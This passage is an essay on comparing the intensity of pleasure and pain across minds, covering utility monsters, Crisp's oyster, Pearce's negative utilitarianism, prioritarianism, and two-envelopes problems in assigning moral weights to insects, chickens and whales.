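Changing the number would take the programmer very little work. Many programs store numbers in a 64-bit format that can hold values up to about 10³⁰⁸, so the new number would take up no more memory than the old one. A common 32-bit format stops at about 3 × 10³⁸, and anything larger is usually stored as a special value called "infinity". If the stored number were the strength of the feeling, a yayfly whose number exceeded the 32-bit limit would be infinitely happy.

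The number's effect depends on the rest of the program. Suppose the simulated yayfly gives flying a 5 and resting a 2, and does whichever has the higher number. If we multiply both numbers by 10⁴⁸, it still flies. If every line of code that uses the numbers first divides them by 10⁴⁸, the program behaves exactly as before, and we have only changed the units.

Suppose we multiply only the pleasure of flying, and the program scores a flame in the yayfly's path at −20. The yayfly turns back if flying scores 5 but goes through the flame if flying scores 25, so a fivefold increase gives it a stronger motive. The rest of the 10⁴⁸-fold increase makes no further difference, because nothing else in the program could have stopped the yayfly.

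The claim that the program feels enormous joy requires further assumptions. The program must be conscious, some feature of it must make a feeling intense, and changing the variable must increase that feature by a factor of 10⁴⁸. The feature can't be the number itself, for the reasons just given, or the power to override other motives, which stopped increasing at 25. It might be the amount of physical activity involved in the feeling, but changing one number adds almost no activity. Adding that much would require a huge computer. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so a computer with 10⁴⁸ components devoted to one yayfly's joy would use up the planet even if each component had only about a hundred atoms.

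Pearce would say that the simulated yayfly fails the first requirement. He doesn't think any ordinary digital computer can be conscious, because he doubts that its separate operations could combine into a single experience. He believes that brains combine theirs through quantum effects, and he suspects that only minds made of carbon and liquid water can feel pleasure or pain. He admits that this is a minority view and says experiments could settle it. If he is right, the yayfly feels nothing, whatever number the programmer enters.

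## What would follow for ethics if intensities differ enormously?

Suppose we somehow found out that Omar enjoys everything a thousand times as intensely as Nina, and we have one hot bath to give away. Classical utilitarians, who want the largest possible total of pleasure minus pain, would give it to Omar, even if the alternative were baths for 999 people like Nina. They would do this even though he hasn't earned it and may be no nicer than she is. They give each unit of pleasure the same weight no matter who feels it, and Omar gets a thousand units from a bath that would give Nina one.

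The same arithmetic applies to pain. If Omar's toothache is a thousand times as intense as Nina's, he should get the only painkiller. That seems much less unfair than giving him all the baths.

### Nozick's monster

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick turned this arithmetic into an objection to utilitarianism. He imagined *utility monsters*, which gain far more from any sacrifice than the people who make it lose. If an apple gives most people 1 unit of pleasure and gives the monster 100, utilitarians seem committed to giving it every apple, and to letting it eat us if it would enjoy that even more.

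Omar isn't quite a utility monster, because he would eventually tire of baths. *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* explains that utilitarians favour sharing only because people get less from each extra helping. If a person's second bath of the month gave half as much pleasure as the first, the third gave a third as much, and so on, Omar would get about a thousand baths before Nina got one, but she would eventually get one. Nozick's monster never tires of anything, so nobody else gets any apples.

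Some utilitarians accept the conclusion. *Humans are utility monsters* argues that people already treat themselves as monsters in relation to smaller animals. Many people think it would be repugnant to wipe out humanity to save any number of nematodes, which are tiny worms, because humans are so much more intelligent and emotionally complex. They have little ground to object if a creature as far above us as we are above worms makes the same argument. This is a problem for anyone who favours humans because of what they can feel, but it has less force against people who favour humans out of loyalty to their own species or because they think humans have rights. Nozick believed that rights limit what we may do to people for the sake of a larger total.

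In *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, Barta (2021) objects that Nozick's limits would let someone leave a girl to drown in a shallow pond to avoid getting wet. I doubt that we have to choose between these extremes, because we can have a duty to ruin our clothes to save a child without having a duty to let a utility monster eat us.

Derek Parfit replied that we can't imagine the monster's life even dimly. For its happiness to outweigh the misery of billions of people, he said, its life would have to be millions of times as worth living as that of the luckiest person we know. The gap between its life and ours would be like the gap between ours and that of a barely conscious creature. Our horror at the example may therefore be weak evidence.

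Parfit gives us a reason to distrust our intuition, but he doesn't show that a utility monster is impossible. Barta thinks people may one day be able to build one. A less extreme monster is easy to imagine. If a man got a hundred times as much pleasure from apples as anyone else, most of us would still think other people should have some.

Hausman says the utility monster is impossible because comparing the sizes of different people's gains is arbitrary. If minds share no unit, it is neither true nor false that the monster gains more than we lose. But utilitarians could then no longer say that curing one man's agony does more good than curing another man's itch. Barta adds that people often have to act as though they could make such comparisons, because otherwise they couldn't choose between their options.

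In *Negative Utility Monsters*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that more good years alone can't make the monster's gain enormous, because extra years are only a minor bonus once someone has had time for the projects that matter most to her. But the badness of suffering has no such limit, so he instead imagines a monster that starts in as much misery as we like. If an apple would greatly relieve that misery, it seems right to give the monster the apple.

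Chappell concludes in *Num Nums* (2021), a blog post about the paper, that we react differently to the two monsters because we think benefits matter more when they go to someone worse off. This explanation fits the bath and the painkiller. If he's right, people who object to Nozick's monster object to giving more to someone who already has plenty, not to giving intense feelings extra weight.

### The oyster's long life

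Nozick's example makes pleasure more intense, while one by the British philosopher Roger Crisp makes it last longer. In his guidebook to Mill's *Utilitarianism*, Crisp asks the reader to imagine being a soul in heaven, waiting for a life on earth. An angel offers a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster. Haydn will be successful, cheerful and popular, and will die at 77. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul picks Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

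If the amount of pleasure in a life is intensity multiplied by duration, the soul should accept the oyster's life once it is long enough. If Haydn's pleasures are on average a thousand times as intense as the oyster's, the oyster's total exceeds his after 77,000 years, and if they are a million times as intense, after 77 million years. Even if their intensities differed as much as the brightness of a supernova and a glow-worm, the oyster's total would exceed his after about 10⁴² years. But most people would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster lived.

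A hedonist can answer that this preference is unreliable. We may be ignoring duration, as the colonoscopy patients did, and nobody can picture 77 million years. We may also be imagining our own boredom, though the oyster isn't bored. I find this answer fairly convincing for 77,000 years and less so for 10⁴², though I can't picture either.

Mill would have said that Haydn's pleasures are better in kind than an oyster's. On his test, one pleasure is higher than another if people who know both well would not give it up for any amount of the other, even if it comes with more discontent. Nobody has been both a composer and an oyster, so nobody can apply the test to them directly, but many people know both string quartets and drunken baths and could compare those.

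The appeal to quality helps only if Mill means "any amount". If higher quality just made a pleasure count a hundred times as much, the oyster's life would still be better if it lasted a hundred times longer. If no amount of the lower pleasure is enough, we face a problem like Temkin's series of lives. We could line up hundreds of pleasures between the joy of composing a symphony and the pleasure of the bath, each slightly less good than the one before. Some pleasure in the line would have to be better than any amount of the next one, though the two are nearly the same.

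Critics of Mill also ask what makes the higher pleasure better. If it is better because it is more pleasant, the difference in quality is just a difference in quantity. Otherwise, something other than pleasure must matter, and Mill is no longer a hedonist.

Mill's test also doesn't protect us from utility monsters. Suppose the monster writes music far better than Haydn's, and anyone who could appreciate both kinds of pleasure would refuse to trade a minute of the monster's for any amount of ours. On Mill's view, no amount of our pleasure could then outweigh that minute, which is a much larger gap than Omar's factor of a thousand.

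### Pain first, bliss later

Pearce hopes for and expects bliss billions of times richer than ours, but this does not commit him to favoring the utility monster. In *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, Pearce (2017) calls himself a negative utilitarian and says that preventing pain should always come before creating pleasure. He writes that "there isn't a moral urgency to maximizing superhappiness" as there is to abolishing suffering, and he thinks nobody does wrong by being slow to produce superhappiness.

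His "billions" therefore matter much less to his ethics than to his predictions. If posthuman bliss turned out to be only twice as intense as ours, he would still want to free hens from pain first, and for the same reason. But he still needs some comparisons, because someone who wants to prevent as much suffering as possible has to know whether a hen suffers more than a shrimp.

Small pains, however, don't seem important enough to deserve this priority. *Against Negative Utilitarianism* argues that preventing a pinprick is worth less than creating a googolplex units of happiness (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). It adds that few people hold the simple view that only avoiding pain matters. Pearce does value happiness, but if preventing pain *always* comes first, he should still prevent the pinprick rather than create the happiness.

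A more popular view gives priority only to extreme suffering, such as torture, which no amount of happiness can outweigh. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* defends this view against an objection that weighs bliss against torture. It argues that classical utilitarianism has similar but worse counterexamples. We can construct one by imagining a utility monster that enjoys watching torture so intensely that a classical utilitarian should supply the victims. That seems worse than passing up a great deal of bliss to spare someone from torture. But the threshold view has the same difficulty as Mill's, because it implies that no amount of happiness can outweigh a pain that just reaches the threshold, while enough happiness can outweigh a slightly milder one.

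In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce says he thinks classical utilitarians are committed to making as much *utilitronium* as possible. This is matter and energy arranged to produce as much pure bliss as possible, much like Shulman's hedonium. If only the total matters, we should convert everything within reach, including ourselves and other animals, and send out self-copying probes at nearly the speed of light to convert other galaxies. Pearce says the commitment holds even though this may be thousands of years away, because a strict utilitarian can't care less about pleasure just because it comes later.

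Pearce asks why this prospect appeals to almost no one, while a life of intelligent bliss attracts at least some people. One reason is that a woman whose mood rose permanently would keep most of her memories and values, but if she were turned into utilitronium, the bliss wouldn't seem to be hers. Pearce isn't sure that this should matter, since people don't usually complain that an orgasm lasts too long or that they lose their sense of self during it.

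Pearce also objects to uniform bliss on practical grounds, because creatures without gradients of bliss can't respond to good and bad news. This gives utilitarians a good reason to keep some clever minds running for now, but not to want those minds in the end. If machines could maintain the utilitronium, the minds would be using matter that could be in ecstasy.

He suggests a compromise, which he admits is theoretically inelegant. We could convert the universe outside the region where people live into utilitronium, and leave the minds inside that region with gradients of bliss. He thinks most people wouldn't care if someone turned a rock on the far side of the moon into utilitronium. A classical utilitarian would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible total pleasure, though her principles would give her no reason to spare the inhabited region. A negative utilitarian would have no urgent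 reason to convert the rock.

### Making the scale matter less

Other views accept that Omar's pleasure from a bath is a thousand times as intense as Nina's but deny that his claim to one is a thousand times as strong.

*Prioritarians* believe that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and Chappell thinks this idea lies behind our reactions to the two monsters. A simple version takes the square root of each person's welfare before adding. If an apple takes Nina from 4 units to 9, her contribution to the total rises from 2 to 3. If a monster with a million units gets the same 5 units from the apple, its contribution rises by only 0.0025. The monster would need to gain about 2,000 units to add as much as Nina does. On this version, Nina should have the apple if the monster would get 100 times as much pleasure from it as she would, but the monster should have it if it would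 get 1,000 times as much.

Prioritarianism, which gives priority to the worse off, has odd results when one creature's whole range is narrow. Suppose a hen's pleasure never rises above 1, and a man who has just lost his job is at 2. Even at her happiest, the hen is worse off than he is, so prioritarians should give more weight to a benefit for her than to an equal benefit for him.

We could instead say that intensity itself has diminishing value, whoever feels it. If the value of a moment is the square root of its intensity, Omar's bath is worth about 32 of Nina's instead of 1,000. The drawback is that duration then matters more relative to intensity, which favors the oyster. If Haydn's pleasures are a thousand times as intense as the oyster's but only 32 times as valuable, the oyster overtakes him after about 2,400 years instead of 77,000.

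This view is also hard to distinguish from a disagreement about the facts. Someone who says Omar's bath is a thousand times as intense as Nina's but only 32 times as valuable will make the same trades as someone who says it is 32 times as intense.

A third approach is to care equally about each creature's place within its own range. *Destroying the Utility Monster*, a forum post, proposes that all the good things that could happen to an individual add up to 1 and all the bad things to −1. A utility monster then has no more to gain than anyone else. This resembles the zero-one rule, but one can hold it as a moral principle without believing that all creatures feel equally intensely.

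I think judging a creature's welfare by its place in its own range is attractive mainly when we don't know how wide the ranges are. When we do know, this view can make a creature's moral claims depend on feelings it never has. Suppose a woman's best possible feeling is +10 and she is usually at +8. A gene therapy raises her maximum to +1,000, but she never does anything that would take her above +8. She feels exactly as she did before, yet she has gone from four-fifths of her maximum to less than a hundredth of it. On this view, the therapy has made her much worse off, and we could improve her life by destroying her ability to feel anything better than +8.

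### What is an insect worth?

In practice, we rarely know how intensities compare. Suppose we think there is an even chance that an insect's best moment is as intense as a human's, and an even chance that it is only a thousandth as intense. It seems natural to take the average. If a human's best moment counts as 1, the insect's counts as

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.5005.

So an insect counts about half as much as a human. But we could just as well have set the insect's best moment at 1. The human's is then either 1 or 1,000, and the average is

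0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 500.5.

Now the insect counts about 1/500 as much as a human, although the evidence is the same. If we could give the best moment of their lives to either one person or a hundred insects, the insects' total would be larger in human units, by 50 to 1, but the person's would be larger in insect units, by 500.5 to 100. The two calculations lead to opposite choices for any number of insects from 2 to 500.

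Philosophers compare this to an old puzzle about money, the *two-envelopes problem*. One envelope contains twice as much as the other. You pick one and call the amount in it *x*. The other seems equally likely to contain 2*x* or half of *x*, which averages 1.25*x*, so you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake is to treat *x* as the same amount in both cases. If the envelopes contain £10 and £20, swapping gains you £10 when *x* is £10 and loses you £10 when *x* is £20, so on average you gain nothing.

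The unit can shift in the same way with the insect:

| What might be true | In human units (human, insect) | In insect units (human, insect) |
|---|---|---|
| Their best moments are equally intense | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| The insect's is a thousandth as intense | 1, 0.001 | 1,000, 1 |

Both columns have the same ratios, but in insect units the second row dominates the average because much more is at stake if it is true. To decide between the columns, we can ask what we would conclude if we learned that the ratio was a thousand. Concluding that insects feel less than we had feared would favour human units, while concluding that we feel more than we had realised would favour insect units.

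Brian Tomasik thinks the two envelopes problem can be solved only when our uncertainty is about facts. In *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, he supposes that pleasure is the number of neurons firing per second in certain hotspots. In his example, a human has been measured at 1, and two elephants together are equally likely to be at 0.5 or 2. The average for the elephants is 1.25, so we should make them happy rather than the human. There is no paradox because the unit stays the same.

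Suppose we know all the facts but are torn between two moral views. On one, the elephants together matter half as much as the human, and on the other, twice as much. If the human counts as 1 on both views, the elephants' average again seems to be 1.25. But someone who holds the first view could multiply all its numbers by 1,000 and still make the same choices. The human's average would then be 500.5 and the elephants' 251, so the human would matter more. We have no basis for choosing between these sets of numbers, because neither view includes a rule for converting its units into the other's.

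Tomasik shows that this can happen within a single human life. Jim has a happy childhood, develops cancer at 23 and dies after months of suffering. A classical utilitarian scores his happiness at +10 and his suffering at −1, for a total of +9. A negative utilitarian thinks the suffering outweighs the happiness by ten to one, so she could score them at +10 and −100, or at +0.1 and −1. If we give each view a 50 per cent chance of being right, the average value of Jim's life is −40.5 using her first pair of scores and about +4 using her second. So we can't tell from the average whether it was good that Jim lived.

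Tomasik instead suggests imagining a parliament in which each moral view has a faction. The factions bargain over how to spend money and effort without converting their values into one unit.

Michael St. Jules, who once shared Tomasik's doubts about such averages, now thinks we should usually use human units. We know pain and pleasure from our own experience, and we care about them because of what that experience is like. A man with a migraine wouldn't find it any better or worse if he learned that human brains have 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion, and presumably he wouldn't find it a thousand times worse if he learned how little insects feel. We don't know how far other animals have something like our experience, but that is a question of fact. St. Jules compares it to finding out that ice is water. There would be more water in the world than we had thought, but the water we already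 knew about would be no more or less important.

Using human units has a strange consequence, which St. Jules illustrates with intelligent aliens. Suppose we and the aliens agree that their feelings are equally likely to be twice as intense as ours or half as intense. Measured in our units, their feelings are on average 1.25 times as intense as ours, and measured in their units, ours are on average 1.25 times as intense as theirs. Each side therefore thinks the other should come first. Similarly, if Nina and Omar each used their own feelings as the unit, each would conclude that the other should have the bath first. St. Jules doesn't find the disagreement objectionable, because each side knows its own feelings directly and not the other's.

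He also admits that "human units" may not be a single unit. We can be unsure how one of our own pains compares with another, or how pleasure compares with getting what we want. In such cases, he too would use something like a parliament. Jim's life is one such case, since both his joys and his pains are human experiences.

If there is a fact about how the insect's pleasure compares with ours, I think St. Jules is right about the insect, since it's very hard to believe we could learn from studying insects that our own baths had been a thousand times as pleasant as we thought. But we should measure pleasure in units of some pleasure we have felt, not the human peak, which most of us have never reached. If there is no fact about how the insect's pleasure compares with ours, we are choosing how to value the insect, and Tomasik's warning applies.

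Holden Karnofsky faced this problem in deciding how to allocate grants at Open Philanthropy, which he then led. Writing for it in 2018, he considered someone evenly split between giving chickens 1 per cent of the weight of humans and giving them none. Measured in human units, a chicken's average weight is 0.5 per cent of a human's, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people by the same amount, but helping 100,000 chickens is worse. Measured in chicken units, a person is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them. The average is then astronomical, so helping the people is better in both cases. Karnofsky found the first method more intuitive but saw no clear principle for choosing it.

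Karnofsky's solution was to divide the money into "buckets", one for each broad view of what matters, and spend each bucket on what does the most good by that view's standards. He also wanted a bucket to get more money when it had an unusually good opportunity. Suppose a dollar normally buys the equivalent of five good human years for chickens, but only 1/500 of a year for people. Then a treatment for a rare disease turns up that would give people two years per dollar. Someone who used only the average would turn it down, because two is less than five. Karnofsky would fund it, because it is a thousand times as good as what the human bucket can usually buy.

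Dividing the money into buckets is sensible for an organisation that doesn't want all its spending to depend on one doubtful number, but somebody still has to decide how big each bucket should be. That is hardly easier than deciding how much a chicken counts, though a mistake about the size of a bucket does less damage than one that sends all the money to the wrong place.

### One chance in a hundred

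Human units are generous to insects, but they are far more generous to minds that might feel much more than we do. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that a whale feels as intensely as a human and a 1 per cent chance that it feels a million times as intensely. In human units it counts as

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,001 people.

If we measure pleasure in human units, we should choose one whale's pleasure over that of 10,000 people, although we are 99 per cent sure that this is a terrible mistake. In whale units, a human counts as about 0.99 of a whale, so the whale counts as only about 1.01 people.

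A high enough intensity can dominate a moral calculation even if it is very unlikely. With the supernova's ratio of 10⁴⁰, a one in 10³⁰ chance of such intensity would make a single mind count for as much as 10¹⁰ people, more than are now alive. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this kind of problem *Pascal's mugging*, because someone who reasons this way would hand over his wallet to any stranger who promised a large enough reward. Tomasik notes that if we give any weight to the idea that value rises exponentially with the number of neurons, a person with 0.00001 per cent more neurons than everyone else might outweigh the rest of humanity. That person would in turn matter very little compared with a tiny chance of an astronomically large mind.

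St. Jules considers a similar argument in which large brains contain vast numbers of overlapping conscious parts, so that one whale outweighs every living human. He calls this absurd, and says it would be far too fanatical to put whales first because of a tiny chance that it's true. Most people would agree, but someone who makes decisions by averaging over the possibilities needs a reason not to do so in this case.

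The simplest way to stop this is to ignore very small chances. This may work for the chance of one in 10³⁰, but not for a 1 per cent chance, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that. We could ignore the whale's 1 per cent chance by using the median instead of the average, but then we would also ignore a 49 per cent chance.

We could also assign smaller probabilities to larger claims. Suppose each tenfold increase in intensity is a hundred times less likely than the last. A factor of a million, at 1 per cent, adds 10,000 to the whale's weight. A factor of ten million then adds 1,000, the next adds 100, and the total never exceeds about 11,112. If each increase were only ten times less likely, every step would add another 10,000 and the total would grow without limit. To keep the total finite, the probabilities have to fall faster than the intensities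 rise. This seems reasonable, because a mind with enormously intense feelings probably needs physical resources that few minds have.

That still leaves a whale worth 11,000 people, and nearly all of its weight comes from the original 1 per cent chance of a millionfold intensity. I suspect the 1 per cent is the real mistake. People often say "1 per cent" when they mean that they can't rule something out, but nobody has evidence that any creature feels even a hundred times as intensely as we do. If the chance were one in a billion, it would add only a thousandth of a person to the whale's weight.

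Limiting how much value grows with intensity also helps. If value is the square root of intensity, the whale counts as about 11 people. If no mind's feelings can count for more than a hundred humans', it counts as about two. A limit on the value of joy seems acceptable, since few people will feel sorry for a creature whose joy can count for only a hundred times that of the best human life. A limit on the badness of pain is harder to accept, because it implies that even if the whale were suffering a million times as intensely as any human, relieving it would matter no more than relieving a hundred people.

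Tomasik can't simply use his parliament to decide the whale's case, because he thinks averages are fine when the uncertainty is about facts, and how much a whale feels may well be a fact. Karnofsky's buckets don't depend on whether the uncertainty is about facts. A funder with £1 million who took the 1 per cent seriously could set aside £10,000 for the whale, and might do best to spend it on finding out whether whales feel anything that intense.
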